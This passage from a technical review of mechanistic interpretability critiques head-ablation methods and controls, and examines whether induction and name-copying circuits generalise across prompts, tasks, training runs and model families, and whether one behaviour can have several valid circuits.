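| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

In Pythia-70M, removing the MLP did more damage than removing the head (2.16 compared with 1.41), but this doesn't show that the MLP does more of the copying. The MLP is a much larger component: in a standard model with eight heads per layer, an MLP has as many weights as 16 heads. No random MLPs were removed as a control, so it's unclear whether the damage came from losing a contribution to copying or from general disruption.

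The head's effect of 1.41 in Pythia-70M is just as hard to interpret, because it was less than one standard deviation above the average for random heads. The model has only 48 heads, and removing almost any of them may do a lot of damage. The head's effect was clearly larger than that of random heads only in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which are also the three models where ablating the head did more damage than ablating the MLP.

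As Wang notes, Pythia models run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel from the same input, so the MLP can't read what an induction head in its own layer has just copied. In most transformers it can, and removing the MLP could stop the model from using the copied information. That can't explain the damage in Pythia-70M, where the MLP must affect copying either directly through the logits or through later layers.

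### Large falls from a tiny baseline

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses a stricter procedure with three steps. The first ranks heads by how varied their outputs are across inputs. For each head, Xu collects its outputs on many prompts in a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$ and calculates

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

This is 1 if the head always writes in the same direction and larger if its output varies in many directions. Adding up the excess over 1 during training gives a score that needs no knowledge of the task. The second step keeps heads with the right attention pattern, for example those that give the token an induction head should find at least 50 times the attention it would get if attention were uniform. The third step ablates the remaining heads together and compares the damage with that from ablating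 random heads in the same layers and from ablating all the heads in those layers.

To test induction in three larger models, Xu used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens in which a random pair "A B" occurs once and the final token is A. The intact models ranked B first in only 4.05, 1.00 and 4.80 percent of the sequences. The percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Model | Heads ablated | Intact | Induction heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
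|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 81 | 5 | 88 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 96 | 0 | 26 |

The targeted ablations removed nearly all the correct answers, and Xu concludes that these small circuits are causally necessary for induction. This conclusion is fair for the few sequences the models originally got right, but it leaves out the 95 to 99 percent they already got wrong. In OLMo 1B, it depends on only 20 of the 2,000 sequences, and ablating random heads more than doubled the number of correct answers. Measuring the logit or log-probability of B would use all 2,000.

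Different ablations are also hard to compare when so few answers are correct. Ablating eight or nine previous-token heads reduced accuracy to between 0 and 0.30 percent, which is too low to tell which kind of head matters more. The random-head figures reported for that experiment are identical to those in the table, even though the previous-token circuits contain many more heads, so the same figures can hardly be a matched control for both.

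One random set is also too few. Xu tested a wider group of 11 induction heads in Pythia 1B and found that ablating the first matched set of random heads raised accuracy from 4.05 to 36.05 percent. With eight more random sets, accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 28.30 percent and averaged 8.02 percent. Xu could not explain the increases. A researcher who drew only the set that gave 0.65 percent would conclude that random heads matter almost as much as induction heads.

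Xu has better evidence from tests in which scores could drop further. In a 51-million-parameter model that had learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, ablating four heads reduced accuracy from 84.3 to 15.1 percent, whereas ablating four others in the same layer left it at 84.7 percent. On ordinary web text, ablating OLMoE's four induction heads lowered the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much as ablating random heads did.

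### Replacing a head with the best constant

Matched controls show how unusual a head's effect is, but the effect itself still includes whatever harm the replacement value causes. Optimal ablation, introduced in the first section, reduces that harm. In symbols, the constant that Li and Janson use is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the intact model's. No formula gives $a^*$, so they start from the component's average and improve it by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed.

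The constant chosen by optimal ablation differs from the mean only because of how the rest of the model responds to it. If the error were the squared distance between the replacement and the original value, the mean would be the best constant. Suppose a head writes +1 or −1 equally often, and a later component adds 4 to the right answer's logit in both cases but adds nothing when it receives 0. Mean ablation supplies 0 and lowers the logit by 4, so the head looks essential. Optimal ablation can supply +1 on every input and leave the logit unchanged. Optimal ablation measures the head's importance better here, because the later component responds the same way to both values.

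On the name task in GPT-2 small, the measured importance of most components fell sharply, as the first section described, and their order changed. Optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with patching from matched prompts, higher than any other method tested. It therefore gives a similar ranking without requiring matched prompts.

The choice of ablation method also changes how good a circuit looks. When Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task, the best one under optimal ablation had 62 percent less error than the best under mean ablation and 88 percent less than the best under resampling. The hand-made circuit also compared better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had only 29 percent less error. Under the other methods, the search found smaller circuits with about 85 percent less error than the hand-made one. Li and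 Janson take this as support for optimal ablation because the hand-made circuit arguably contains the important components. Their reasoning is partly circular, since ablation is also the main evidence for that circuit.

Using an optimal constant can also make a search for important layers more precise. Li and Janson removed the subject of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, then restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time to see how much of the right answer's probability returned. When they removed the subject with random noise, the best group of layers restored 20.2 percent, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 restored 7.0 percent on average. With an optimal constant, the figures were 42.6 and 1.7 percent, so the important layers stood out more clearly.

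A trained constant is specific to one dataset and one measure of error, and studies use different measures. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains each constant for up to 1,000 steps to minimise the loss on the task, ending early if performance on separate validation data stops improving. A constant trained this way may help the model give correct answers that the intact model would have missed, whereas Li and Janson's constants are trained only to make the ablated model agree with the intact one.

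Even an ordinary average can preserve part of a head's effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* examines neurons in GPT-2 small that activate during induction and adjust the model's confidence. Replacing the top induction head's output with its average on repeated text lowered one neuron's activation only from about 9 to about 8. The suggested reason is that induction heads send a general signal that induction has occurred, which the average retains. Ablating with this average would then make the signal seem unimportant, because it is the same for every repeated sequence in the dataset.

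### What to check before relying on an ablation

Several precautions follow from these cases, and most of them cost little.

- **Test the hook.** With head $k$ ablated, changing $z_k$ should have no effect on the layer's output, and the vectors of the other heads should pass through unchanged. Checking that the 12 removals add up to the layer's whole output is not enough, because the faulty method passes that test too.
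- **Choose a task the model can do, and report log-probability with accuracy.** A comparison task needs a reasonable baseline as well. If accuracy is low, the number of correct answers is more informative than a percentage fall.
- **Select heads on one set of prompts and measure them on another.** The random controls should match the selected heads in number and layer, and there should be enough draws to show how much the controls vary. Huang's 1,000 draws needed no extra runs of the model because they reused the single-head results. Controls for a group ablation do need new runs, but Xu's results in Pythia 1B show why one is too few.
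- **Ablate likely substitutes together.** A small effect from removing one induction head says little if others remain.
- **Try a second replacement value.** Mean or optimal ablation can show whether a large effect under zero ablation comes mostly from losing a constant.

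## Whether a circuit holds for other prompts, training runs and models

A well-controlled ablation shows what a set of heads contributes in one trained model on one collection of prompts. The circuit might fail on reworded prompts, serve only one task, change with further training or be absent from other models. Other circuits in the same network might also pass the same tests. Each possibility has to be tested separately, and much of the existing evidence concerns the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small.

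### Prompts that the algorithm should get wrong

Kevin Wang and colleagues summarised that circuit as a three-step algorithm: find the names in the prompt, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts on which this algorithm cannot work. One variant inserts "Mary was happy" just before "John gave a drink to", so both names occur twice and the algorithm would discard both. A second variant adds another sentence about Mary, so a rule that suppresses the most repeated name would choose "John".

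The researchers ran the full model and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. They then built a new circuit for each variant by adding connections to the original one. The table gives the average logit differences.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
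| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model does worse on the variants but still favours the right name. Nainani and colleagues write that it does so about 89 percent of the time when "Mary" occurs twice. That figure seems to be the average logit difference converted to a probability, since $1/(1+e^{-2.12}) = 0.89$, and not the share of correct answers. The original circuit has near-perfect accuracy on both variants, although the algorithm it supposedly carries out should fail on them.

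This happens because researchers test a circuit by mean-ablating every connection outside it, and the original circuit includes connections into the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John". With the other connections ablated, those heads cannot detect that "Mary" is repeated too. The S-inhibition heads then receive a signal about "John" alone, so the name movers attend less to "John" and copy "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, where S2 is the second mention of the subject. It is a by-product of the test, because S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

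To find out how the full model handles the new prompts, the researchers repeated the original study's path patching on them. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects. The repeated "Mary" also sends a signal through the duplicate-token heads, which works against the right answer. Adding ten connections for each extra "Mary" gave circuits that retained a little over three-quarters of the model's logit difference. The new circuits have the same 26 heads as the original, and 110 of their 120 or 130 connections come from it. Some of this overlap was guaranteed because the researchers started from the original circuit and only added to it, but the new path patching could have identified different heads and did not.

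The model apparently succeeds because some heads favour one repetition over the other. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to "John" even in the full model. Previous-token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer. So the heads keep their functions on the new prompts, but the three-step algorithm describes only the prompts it was based on.

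Larger changes to the task may require different connections. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used automatic methods to find name circuits on one form of prompt and scored them on others. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on prompts with two people scored 0.93 on those prompts and 1.02 on passive sentences, but 0.63 on prompts with three people. Transfer can also work in only one direction. In another set of results from the paper, a circuit found with the names in one order scored 0.87 on that order but 0.54 on a second order. The circuit found on the second order scored 0.94 on its own prompts and 0.93 on the first order.

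### Heads shared between tasks

If every task had its own circuit, a complete list of circuits would be hardly simpler than the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for components that different tasks share in GPT-2 medium. They first repeated the analysis of the name task and found all the classes of head from GPT-2 small. Unlike its counterparts in GPT-2 small, negative mover 19.1 helps the model, because it attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit.

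The second task, Colored Objects, gives a worked example, then lists three things, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time.

Path patching showed a similar chain of heads. Duplicate-token and induction heads link the second mention of "pencil" to the first. Three "content gatherer" heads carry information about the question to the final position, where mover heads copy a colour. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent, about what random guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9 percent.

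The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads, and 25 of them (78 percent) belong to both. The other seven are three inhibition heads and head 19.1 in the name circuit, and the three content gatherers in the colour circuit. These counts depend on the threshold Merullo and colleagues used, which kept the top 2 percent of heads at each stage of path patching.

Circuits for two tasks could contain the same head and have no computation in common, because the head may do a different job in each. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that has three apparently unrelated behaviours. It links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one, which helps to measure the width of a line.

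In the colour task, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours and give the mover heads no useful signal. To test the heads' function directly, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, with no new mistakes. It was 81.5 percent when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1 percent when they changed only head 19.1.

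The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than the response of the mover heads, because the intervention itself specified which colours were wrong. The experimenters did not alter the mover heads directly, but these heads attended less to the wrong colours and their contribution to the right answer's lead roughly tripled, as expected from the name circuit. The link between inhibition and copying therefore also holds on inputs that have little in common with the name prompts.

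Other pairs of tasks share much less. Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete a span of years with a later year has essentially no overlap with its name circuit. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports strong transfer between circuits for two arithmetic tasks in small Qwen3 models, but only limited transfer between two parsing tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from the work on the name circuit that reuse can occur, but that one should not presume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

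### The same function in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models, which have published snapshots covering 300 billion tokens. To find the circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they used gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection, then kept the smallest set of connections that retained at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

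Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, a head that raises the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour late in training, as head 11.0 was acquiring more of it. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

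To find out whether the algorithm changed too, the researchers split the name task into three steps and measured each one by path patching. At every snapshot, they identified the heads that currently performed a step and calculated

$$\frac{\text{effect of ablating those heads' input to the next stage}}{\text{effect of ablating every head's input to the next stage}}.$$

For the last step, the next stage is the logits. Name movers and copy-suppression heads scored above 70 percent at that step, and the earlier steps generally scored above 50 percent. The scores stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, and were also high in the larger models. The researchers chose the heads afresh at each snapshot, partly because ablating them had an effect, so the method tends to produce high scores. It could still have revealed a new algorithm if heads of another kind had taken over.

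The steps varied somewhat between models. The circuit in Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads, while those in the larger models did. In all of the models, copy-suppression heads helped by lowering the wrong name's score, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 on the name task.

A function, such as copying the attended name, can therefore recur even though the head that performs it changes, sometimes within one training run. Head numbers within a layer don't correspond between separate runs. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping the weights of heads 3 and 7 leaves the model's output unchanged, and which of them becomes the name mover is a matter of chance. Huang reran the audited copying experiment on DistilGPT2, and the procedure selected heads 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 3.2 and 5.0. Only 0.7 was also on the list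 for GPT-2 small, and Huang claims that the procedure carries over, but not the circuit.

Snapshots of one Pythia training run cannot show how much a circuit would vary if training restarted from different random weights. The Pythia models also all share a design and a training set, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge, so results that agree across them may not hold for other model families.

### Other model families

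The attention pattern of an induction head recurs widely across models, but heads with this pattern may not have the same effect in each model. Saldaña Ulloa measured the highest prefix-matching score in each of eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. These scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Yet only three of the models were clearly hurt more by ablating the highest-scoring head alone than by ablating a random one.

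Saanum and colleagues repeated their ablations in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. Their sequences require an induction head to take account of which kind of block it is in. In each model, they removed all the heads whose output reliably identified the kind of block and compared the damage with that from removing random heads. The results were generally consistent with their earlier results in Qwen2.5 models. This is stronger replication than finding the same attention pattern, because it tests a link between two kinds of head.

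Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that how widely a circuit spreads across heads depends mainly on the design of the attention layers. Each head in Pythia has its own keys and values, while groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share them (grouped-query attention). Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to cause 80 percent of the possible damage.

| Model | Logit difference on the name task | Heads removed, name task | Heads removed, induction |
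|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 5 | more than 20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 2 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 1 | 6 |

The contrast on induction holds across a fourteenfold range of sizes in Qwen2.5, but the two families also differ in training data, tokenisers and training methods. Venkatesh concedes that only comparing matched models, trained with and without shared keys and values, could isolate the cause.

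The name results are weaker. A logit difference of 0.29 makes the right name only 1.3 times as probable as the wrong one, so these models were barely doing the task. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head was in layer 0, and removing that layer's heads also cut accuracy on factual questions by 93 to 97 percent. The removal seems to have damaged basic information that every task needs, as with the early heads in Huang's experiment, rather than a compact name circuit. The control, a random head from the middle layers, cannot rule this out.

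A failed replication of an induction circuit may reflect a harder test rather than a missing circuit. Venkatesh concludes that Pythia-160M has no measurable induction circuit, but Saldaña Ulloa found a head in that model with a prefix-matching score of 0.98, and Wang removed most of the model's copying gain by freezing five heads. The prompts probably explain the disagreement. Venkatesh used random text in which a single pair of tokens recurs, whereas the other two used longer repeated sequences. In Xu's tests, even larger models rarely completed a single recurring pair correctly.

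### Induction between features in a large model

In large models with MLPs, the current token may be a poor description of what an induction head matches. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions, called features, have a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

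Suppose features $f_i$ have strengths $a_i$ at the current position $t$ and $b_i$ at an earlier position $s$. Leaving out a constant and whatever the features fail to capture, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s \;\approx\; \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, f_i^\top W_{QK} f_j$$

This is the expansion that Elhage and colleagues used on the two-layer model, with features in place of individual heads' outputs. The largest terms indicate why a head attended where it did.

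One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends in "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The analysis found a chain like the textbook circuit. Some heads carry information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" both as a name and as the name of an aunt or uncle, and copy it. Even the first step involves meaning, since its heads match a first name with a title that precedes a name.

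Several matches can operate at once. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", one term pairs "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary", as in literal induction, and another pairs features for aunts' and uncles' names with each other.

To test the account, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads that carried most of the information between the two positions, which were 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. They reduced the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only where it entered those heads' attention scores, leaving what the heads would copy unchanged. This is a much narrower intervention than ablating a head. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead, which suggests that it still represented the need for an aunt's name.

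The experiment needed so many heads because other heads compensated for the altered ones. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not altering, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. The case study covers very few prompts and describes no control with an unrelated feature. The method also explains each attention score separately, although a head's attention depends on competition between positions. The researchers left the role of word order for later work.

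Luger and colleagues looked at heads in the same model across a wide range of text. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely, across languages, between opposites or between the first items of two lists. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main query feature represented a vowel sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature represented a line break after a similar sound. The head then copied the line break as a literal induction head would, so all the abstraction in this example is in the QK circuit. This agrees with Olsson and colleagues' proposal that large models complete "A* B* ... A*" with the same kind of circuit, although the evidence here comes from decomposing attention, not from ablation.

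### Several circuits in one network

A single network can contain several circuits that explain the same behaviour equally well. One example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has four hidden units, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and outputs 1 if $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - h_4$ is greater than one half.

| Inputs $a, b$ | $h_1$: $a$ and not $b$ | $h_2$: $b$ and not $a$ | $h_3$: $a$ or $b$ | $h_4$: $a$ and $b$ | $h_1 + h_2$ | $h_3 - h_4$ | Full sum |
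|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an experimenter keeps $h_1$ and $h_2$ and sets the other units to zero, every answer is still right. The same is true if only $h_3$ and $h_4$ are kept. These two circuits share no hidden units and use different logic, yet both are perfectly faithful when measured by accuracy. In all, six of the 16 possible subsets of units pass this test. A stricter measure would help here, because only the full set reproduces the sum of 2.

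Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the problem in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One XOR network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, contained 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. On average, about 536 different assignments of logic gates to a circuit's neurons fitted their activity. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network's states matched them under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

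As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues warn that such tiny networks differ greatly from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

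In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for the name task in GPT-2. They trained a search to find a small set of connections that does the task with all others set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing connections. With either set, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. The sets shared 96 connections, about 4 percent of the connections in the two sets combined. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. The researchers also found a set of only three connections, and when they excluded any one of the three, the search still found another set that did the task well.

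Chen and colleagues distinguish this from the work of backup heads and argue that the alternatives coexist in the normal model, but their figures leave room for doubt. Removing the first set lowered accuracy to 46 percent, no better than guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second set's connections remained. In the XOR network, by contrast, removing either pair of units leaves the other working. The second set may therefore depend on the few connections it shares with the first, or work only when the connections that the search removed are absent. An unrestricted search over about 32,500 connections may also assemble a mechanism that the intact model does not use.

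One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic view, which counts an explanation as good enough if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

The comparison holds only while the rival explanations make identical predictions. In the XOR network, both circuits correctly predict every answer of the intact network. But someone who believed that $h_1$ and $h_2$ were the whole mechanism would wrongly expect removing them to stop the network from computing XOR. Switching the behaviour off reliably requires knowing about both pairs.
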